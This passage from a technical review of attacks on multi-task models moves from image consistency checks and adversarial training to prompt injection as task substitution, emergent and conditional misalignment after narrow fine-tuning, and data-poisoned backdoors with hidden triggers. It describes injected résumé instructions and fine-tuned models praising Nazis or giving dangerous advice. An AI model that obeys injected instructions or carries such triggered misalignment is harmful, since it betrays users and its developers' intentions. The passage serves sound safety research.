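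Klingner and colleagues included their edge-consistency loss in the attack, with a weight of 0.01 or 1. This hardly changed the detection rate, even at a weight of 1 (see the rows for "both tasks and the check"). They infer that an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the check, perhaps because harming the outputs conflicts with keeping their edges in place. But the weight may have been too small to affect the attack. At β = 0.995, Chen and colleagues gave consistency 199 times the weight of the task losses. The two studies measure consistency on different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a wider range would have made the earlier test more convincing.

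Klingner and colleagues also tried O-PGD, an attack designed to evade detection. At strength 8 on KITTI, the check detected 62% of the O-PGD images, compared with 71% for ordinary PGD on segmentation.

Attacks have beaten other kinds of checks, which is a reason for caution about checks between tasks. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) added a small detection network to a classifier, designed an attack that fooled both, and then trained the detection network to counter it. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) attacked a check on whether the objects in an image plausibly belong together. On one dataset, 20% of the ordinary attacks that succeeded in changing an object's label got past the check, compared with 91% of the successful attacks designed to evade it. For example, to pass off a car as a television, the attack also made part of the background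 look like a table. The check used a single task, so the result does not carry over directly to checks between tasks. The attack succeeded less often when the image contained more objects, which suggests that additional constraints make an attacker's job harder.

An attacker may be able to fool both heads at once by targeting the backbone they share. He could take a picture of the same street without the car, record the backbone's features, and then alter the real image until the backbone produces similar features, much as in the attack on hidden tasks. Both heads might then produce outputs that match an empty street, so comparing them would show no conflict. The edge check is better suited to detecting this attack because it also compares the outputs with the image, where the car's outline is still visible. But one missing car affects only a small part of the image and may not lower the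 overall similarity enough to be detected. Neither group tested this attack.

### Auxiliary tasks in adversarial training

Klingner and colleagues propose combining their check with training that helps the network withstand small perturbations. Other tasks can also contribute to that training. Ghamizi and colleagues found in 2021 that extra tasks alone do not reliably protect a model. In *GAT*, Ghamizi and a partly new team later used extra tasks to improve adversarial training, a method they call guided adversarial training.

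The developer starts with a classifier and adds a head for an auxiliary task. No automatic procedure exists for choosing the task, and the main requirement is that labels be easy to obtain. The developer can generate some labels from the images themselves, for example by rotating a picture and training the network to predict the angle, or by cutting it into 16 pieces and training the network to predict how they were shuffled. Other labels come from existing knowledge. For CIFAR-10, the labels grouped the ten classes into animals and vehicles. For chest X-rays, they gave the patient's age or gender, or other diseases that often occur with the main one.

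For each batch of images, PGD generates adversarial examples against the main task only. The network then has four losses to reduce, one for each task on the ordinary images and one for each on the adversarial ones. Mao and colleagues had used a fixed weight of 0.01 for the auxiliary task in their adversarial training. GAT recalculates the weights for every batch with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the weights αᵢ that

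minimise ‖ Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ ‖ subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1,

where gᵢ is the gradient of loss i with respect to the shared parameters.

Suppose two losses have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Equal weights give the direction (1, 1). A small step against it lowers the first loss but leaves the second unchanged, because (1, 1) · (−1, 1) = 0. MGDA sets the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, which gives (0, 1), and a small step against that direction lowers both losses equally. When the shortest combination has length zero, no small step can lower every loss, and training has reached a compromise between the losses.

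GAT also adds a penalty for tasks whose gradients differ. For two gradients of equal length at an angle φ, the penalty reduces to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Among adversarially trained models, those with a lower penalty tended to be more accurate under attack (correlation −0.86). Mao and colleagues argued that unrelated gradients are safer, which seems to contradict this result, but their proof concerned an attack on several tasks, and GAT protects only one.

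The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50 classifier. The first row is ordinary adversarial training, and the attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Auxiliary task | No attack | PGD | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49 | 39.09 | 40.00 | 27.01 |
| Animal or vehicle | 73.70 | 48.38 | 40.90 | 32.54 |
| Shuffled pieces | 43.99 | 32.95 | 23.00 | 29.63 |
| Rotation | 56.51 | 36.13 | 21.00 | 13.82 |

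The animal-or-vehicle task improved accuracy under PGD by 9.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The gain was 5.5 points under AutoAttack and less than one point under Auto-PGD. The other two auxiliary tasks made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary images and mostly made it less robust. The results for the stronger attacks need some caution. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so it should never leave a model with higher accuracy than Auto-PGD does, but it seems to do so for the shuffled pieces. The two tests probably used different settings.

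Balancing the losses accounts for much of the benefit. With equal weights, the animal-or-vehicle model scored 32.16% under PGD, less than with no auxiliary task. The penalty's overall value is less clear, because leaving it out lowered accuracy under PGD from 48.38% to 44.34% but raised accuracy on ordinary images from 73.70% to 83.47%.

*GAT* reports accuracy under PGD attack 3 to 26 points higher than that of methods that add or modify training images, all with the group's own training procedure. The closest of these methods, MaxUp, scored 45.24% under attack but was almost ten points more accurate than GAT on ordinary images. All these scores are far below the best on RobustBench, partly because entries there often use larger models or more data.

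The gains for chest X-rays look larger but are harder to interpret. With gender as the auxiliary task, the AUC for detecting atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) under attack rose from 50 to 83 out of 100, where 50 is no better than guessing. But the classifier without an auxiliary task scored only 58.76 on unaltered images, so it could barely detect the disease even without an attack. For edema, adding gender lowered the AUC under attack from 55.69 to 31.46. Auxiliary tasks helped in 12 of the 18 combinations of disease and auxiliary task.

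The amount of training data can also reverse the effect. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, the rotation task raised accuracy under attack from 12.46% to 39.2%, but with half of the images, it lowered that accuracy from 33.69% to 16.63%. A developer would therefore have to test each auxiliary task with their own data and main task.

The paper presents Auto-PGD and AutoAttack as adaptive attacks, but they adapt to their own progress, not to this particular defence. It does not test attacks that cause consistent errors across tasks, though such a test would hardly apply, because the developer disables the auxiliary heads after training. The finished model therefore has no second output for an attacker to keep consistent or a developer to check.

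Keeping the heads for a consistency check would require making them robust as well. Generating the training examples against both tasks to do this lowered the main task's accuracy under PGD to 36.50% with the animal-or-vehicle task, 24.80% with rotation and 17.20% with the shuffled pieces, all below the 39.09% of ordinary adversarial training.

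## Language models that take their task from a prompt

The consistency checks in the previous section rely on a fixed set of outputs for every image, but a large language model has no separate head for each task. It produces text, and the same text input contains the data and determines whether the model translates, summarises or looks for spam. An attacker who controls part of that input may therefore be able to change the task. Harm from training on one task can also spread to others, because all of them use the same network.

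### One input for the instruction and the data

In a model with heads, the developer's software decides which head to read. An attacker who alters the image x can make the depth map wrong, but he can't turn it into something other than a depth map. A language model f receives an instruction s and some data x as one text and returns

f(s ⊕ x),

where ⊕ joins two texts. Suppose an email program asks a model to summarise each incoming message. The program supplies s, and whoever sent the message supplies x. If the message contains something that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it instead of summarising it.

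Unlike a model with heads, a language model also has no fixed list of tasks, so any evaluation covers only a sample of what users might ask it to do.

The perturbation budget used for attacks on images doesn't apply well to prompted language models. Attacks on images usually have to stay within a small ε, while an attacker who writes an email that the model reads can add whole sentences. The attacker is limited mainly by which part of the input they control.

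### Prompt injection as task substitution

An attack that hides instructions in a language model's data is called prompt injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, defined it as the replacement of one task by another. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who attacked CLIP.) The user's task is the target task, with the instruction sᵗ and the data xᵗ. The attacker has an injected task, with his own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. He can't change sᵗ, but he can replace xᵗ with altered data x̃ that also contains his task. The model then receives

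sᵗ ⊕ x̃,

and the attack succeeds if it performs the injected task instead of the target task.

In one example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming tool. The résumé is the data, and the applicant adds a request to it that makes the model answer "yes". The injected task can also be of the same kind as the target task. For instance, a spammer may want a spam filter to classify a harmless message instead of his own.

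This attacker needs much less access than most attackers in earlier sections. He knows that the application uses a language model, but not which one or what instruction it receives, and he doesn't have to query it.

Liu and colleagues tested seven tasks, each as both target and injected task, which gives 49 pairs. They ran five attacks on ten models. The simplest attack appended the injected task to the data, and the strongest combined several ways of making the model treat the target task as finished. They measured an attack's success by the model's performance on the injected task, using the usual score for that task. On GPT-4, the simplest attack averaged 0.62 and the strongest about 0.75.

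The table shows results for the strongest attack. The "matching rate" is how closely the model's answer under attack matched its answer when given the injected task directly.

| Injected task | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4, injected (range over seven target tasks) | Ten models, injected (average) | Ten models, matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
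| Hate detection | 0.78 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Logical inference | 0.93 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Spam detection | 0.96 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Duplicate sentences | 0.77 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Grammar correction | 0.54 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Summarisation | 0.41 | 0.38–0.42 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The target task made little difference to the attack's success, which ranged only from 0.59 to 0.64 when averaged over the ten models and seven injected tasks. The injected task seems to have mattered much more, with averages from 0.34 to 0.89, but part of that range comes from the scoring. Summaries score low even without an attack because the score counts words shared with a reference summary. GPT-4 did the injected summaries about as well as the ones Liu and colleagues requested directly. Across the 49 pairs of target and injected tasks, its score was at most 0.08 below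 its direct score, and some of that gap is probably chance because each result rests on only 100 examples. The matching rate, which depends less on the difficulty of the task, has a narrower range of 0.67 to 0.90.

Larger models tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and average attack success. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. The evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only ten models, and GPT-4 has a large influence on the correlation, with a listed size more than four times that of the next largest model.

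All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be used as estimates for 2026 models. The benchmark measures only the text a model returns, but an application that can send emails or run programs could turn a substituted task into a harmful action.

### Defences that depend on the task

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences against the strongest attack and found none sufficient. How well a defence worked often depended on the target task.

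One defence has the model paraphrase the data before using it, which can break up the injected instruction. This lowered the attack's average success on GPT-4 from about 0.75 to 0.21. However, even without an attack, it also lowered the grammar correction score from 0.48 to 0.01, probably because paraphrasing removes the errors that the model is supposed to correct.

Another defence checks whether the output is a valid answer to the target task. A spam filter should answer "spam" or "not spam", so a summary would reveal an attack. When the target task was classification, the check missed 15% to 17% of attacks. About 14% of attacks on these tasks injected a task of the same kind as the target, whose answer always looks valid. For summarisation and grammar correction, the check missed every attack, because almost any text could be a valid answer. A model with a separate head for each task doesn't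 need this check, since a depth head can only produce depths, but the depths can still be wrong.

The most effective detector gave the model the suspicious data along with a second task whose answer the developer already knew, such as repeating a secret word. If the word was missing from the output, something in the data had probably redirected the model. This caught at least 88% of the strongest attacks for every target task and almost never raised a false alarm, except for hate detection, where it flagged 7% of the clean texts. But it missed up to 86% of some weaker attacks when the target task was grammar correction. An injected instruction could override the target task without stopping the model from repeating the secret word.

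Liu and colleagues also describe Jatmo, a defence by Piet and colleagues, but did not test it. Jatmo takes a language model that has never learned to follow instructions and fine-tunes it for one task. This model should ignore an injected instruction because it doesn't treat any text as an instruction. Jatmo in effect turns a multi-task model back into a single-task one, so the developer needs a separate model for every task.

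### Training on one task changes behaviour on others

Prompt injection changes a model's answer without changing the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They called this emergent misalignment, in a paper of the same name later published in *Nature*. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, in this case by giving malicious or harmful answers.

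Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write insecure code, using 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that the users never asked for insecure code and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although none of this was in the training data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

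The main test asked free-form questions, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had preregistered. The 6% rate is the better guide to how far the effect spread.

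Two control datasets suggested that the code alone was not the cause. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant appears to have bad intentions when it slips insecure code to an unsuspecting user, but not when it gives the code to a teacher who asked for it.

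In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the main experiment on four models. They asked each of the eight selected questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
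| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score, but fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models. Qwen3's score dropped about a third as much after secure code as after insecure code, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general. The models didn't simply become worse at everything, since Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss in any of them on a broad test of knowledge after training on insecure code.

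### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 240 neutral sentence openings for the models to complete, such as one about how to respond to a betrayal, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the completions from 0 to 10. To separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. They trained each open model with two random seeds.

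GPT-4o again became misaligned, but of the twelve open models, only two became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three others with one seed. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all thirteen models, size correlated with the strength of the effect (0.67), though the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

The division between consistent and inconsistent models is not clear-cut. Averaged over both seeds, Qwen3-235B became 1.1 points more misaligned than its secure copy and counts as consistent. Llama-3.1-70B became 1.5 points more misaligned but counts as inconsistent, because the difference for one seed wasn't statistically significant. The results show that an effect found in one model may be weak or absent in another, but they are weaker evidence that the effect begins at a particular size.

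Other kinds of training data can cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Wrong advice on each subject caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for its own answers and has no text written in bad faith to copy.

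### Explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Because they changed the feature and observed the effect, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

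One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its early training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens the malicious character, and the model also takes on that character's other behaviour. This would explain why harm can spread from code to medical advice, two tasks with little in common. It also fits the original result for code with an educational purpose.

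Costa and Vicente think this is only part of the explanation. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality in the roles of 100 people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question several times in the same role. Costa and Vicente conclude that the models' ability to represent different characters deteriorates. But training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%. On average, it reduced the consistency measure by 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code. Much of the deterioration therefore seems to come from narrow fine-tuning of any kind. The deterioration could also accompany misalignment without causing it.

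Schreiber and Goldstein instead emphasise how long training lasts. They found that models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on other questions. They call misalignment a late effect of overtraining, but "late" here means after the model has learned most of the task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned after that. Their account and Wang and colleagues' could both be right, since theirs concerns when the model changes and Wang and colleagues' concerns what changes in it.

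### Mitigations and what they can hide

Stopping training early is therefore one possible remedy. In the seven training runs where open models became misaligned, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment kept 93% of the task performance on average, and between 75% and 100% in individual runs. Intermediate checkpoints weren't available for GPT-4o, but training it with a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

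However, a statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe. When Schreiber and Goldstein also used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its secure copy, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

Developers can also repair a misaligned model with more training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the share to 0.5%.

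Dubiński and colleagues found that remedies such as mixing harmless data into the training set can leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful chat, then asked the eight questions commonly used to test for misalignment. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they also asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 with the code-like format were 43.3% and 31.2%.

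They call this conditional misalignment. The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Wang and colleagues had also mixed good and bad data, and found mild misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the code was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues may have seen so little at 90% because their good data was chat, which directly trains the kind of answer being tested, whereas Wang and colleagues used secure code. Wang and colleagues also found that the feature for questionable characters became more active with as little as 5% bad data, although their behavioural test found no misalignment at that level.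 Dubiński and colleagues did see misalignment at 5%, but only with the code-like format.

Further training on good data worked better than mixing. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in the code-like format, which was low but still ten times the rate without that cue.

The control with an educational purpose also turned out to produce some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the test questions a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for the copy trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3%).

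Inoculation prompting is a remedy that uses the same idea as the educational dataset. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used this method to train its own models. They found that it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that the added instruction could then trigger it. Even harmless instructions, including requests to be honest, could do so. In a milder version of the experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, 21.6% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

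### Accidental spread and deliberate attacks

A model that misbehaves only after a certain cue resembles one with a backdoor, but in most of these experiments the researchers weren't trying to plant one. They chose the bad data, but the wider effects and many of the cues came from the training. The same could happen to a developer without an attacker. Wang and colleagues mention two possible causes, poor-quality data and training that rewards wrong answers the developer can't recognise as wrong.

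An attacker could poison a language model by supplying bad training data through a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Subtly wrong advice in that data may pass filters that look for openly malicious text. If only the attacker uses the fine-tuned copy, he harms only himself. The attack matters more if other people use the copy or train models on his data.

In another paper, Betley and co-authors describe an experiment, recounted by Dubiński and colleagues, that comes closer to an attack. GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Without this format, the trained model behaved normally. With it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked, and 11% of its answers to the usual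 test questions were misaligned.

An answer about Wagner is harmless on its own, and the 90 answers made up only 3% of the data. An attacker could therefore choose a trigger and plant it with data that looks innocent. He would have much less control over the result than the attacker in BadMerging, who chose the exact class a merged model would assign to an image. He could make the model worse in general but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave to a particular question. The researchers also controlled the whole dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether such data would get past a developer who was looking for it.

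### Are some tasks better protected than others?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests and to keep to the facts they are given, and this training may work better for some tasks than others. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, tested question answering, summarisation and harmful requests. ALLaM, a model trained on Arabic and English, was the only one they tested on all three.

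| Task given to ALLaM | How the researchers tested it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Arabic news | Other models wrote questions to provoke errors | 12.7% |
| Questions about Arabic privacy policies | Other models wrote questions to provoke errors | 6.8% |
| Summaries of Arabic texts | Ordinary requests, no attack | 1.2% |
| Dangerous instructions | 73 requests in each language | 28.8% in English, 31.5% in Arabic |
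| Offensive text | 73 requests in each language | 61.6% in English, 63.0% in Arabic |

Nobody attacked ALLaM on summarisation, so these figures don't show that it is safest at that task. The definition of failure also differs, from an unfaithful statement in the first three rows to a harmful or offensive answer in the last two.

The paper's own comparison also has errors. It lists another Arabic model, Jais-70B, as the least faithful summariser, with a failure rate of 15.67%, but that figure is the share of the models' summaries that Jais-70B marked as faulty when used as a judge. Its own summaries had a failure rate of 6.8%, and GPT-4o's had the highest, 10.6%. These rates depended heavily on the judge, since GPT-4o as judge marked only 1.17% of the same summaries as faulty.

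The comparison between the two kinds of harmful request is sounder, because each model received the same number of both and GPT-4o judged all the answers. In English, all eight models produced offensive text more often than dangerous instructions. Llama-3-8B, for example, gave no dangerous instructions but wrote offensive text in 21.9% of cases. Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that every model was better at withholding dangerous instructions, but Jais-70B was an exception in Arabic, giving dangerous instructions in 65.8% of cases and offensive text in 58.9%. The pattern in English may reflect a choice by the developers, who probably consider a rude text about software engineers less serious than instructions for a bomb. Evidently, a model's safeguards can work for one kind of request and be much weaker for another.

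### What carries over from models with heads

Harm from training data can spread between tasks in both kinds of model. In Zhao and colleagues' models, it spread only between tasks that were found to be related during training. In language models, harm from training on code spread to answers to questions about boredom, so the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which tasks are at risk.

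The Hitler experiment also comes closer than the earlier studies to answering Rezaei and Liu's 2019 question of whether poisoned data for an auxiliary task can plant a backdoor in the main task. The attack used only poisoned data, and the behaviour needed a trigger and appeared on questions unlike those in the training data. But the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model on one mixed dataset, while Rezaei and Liu asked about a model that learns two separate tasks together.

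Other ideas, such as attack transfer, still lack a direct test. Liu and colleagues measured which task a language model performed, not whether an attack on one task also made the model's answer to another task wrong. A researcher could test this by altering a review so that a model misjudges its sentiment, then checking whether the model's summary of the altered review is also wrong.

These studies also don't show whether training a language model on more tasks makes each task easier or harder to attack. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in the number of tasks they learned. Larger models were easier to redirect and more prone to emergent misalignment, but they differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

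Consistency checks between tasks may be less reliable for these models. A developer could ask a model to classify a message and to summarise it, then check whether the answers agree. But both prompts would contain the message, so one injected instruction could change both answers. The secret-word detector is a simple check of this kind, and its failures on grammar correction show that an attack can also change the main task without affecting the second.
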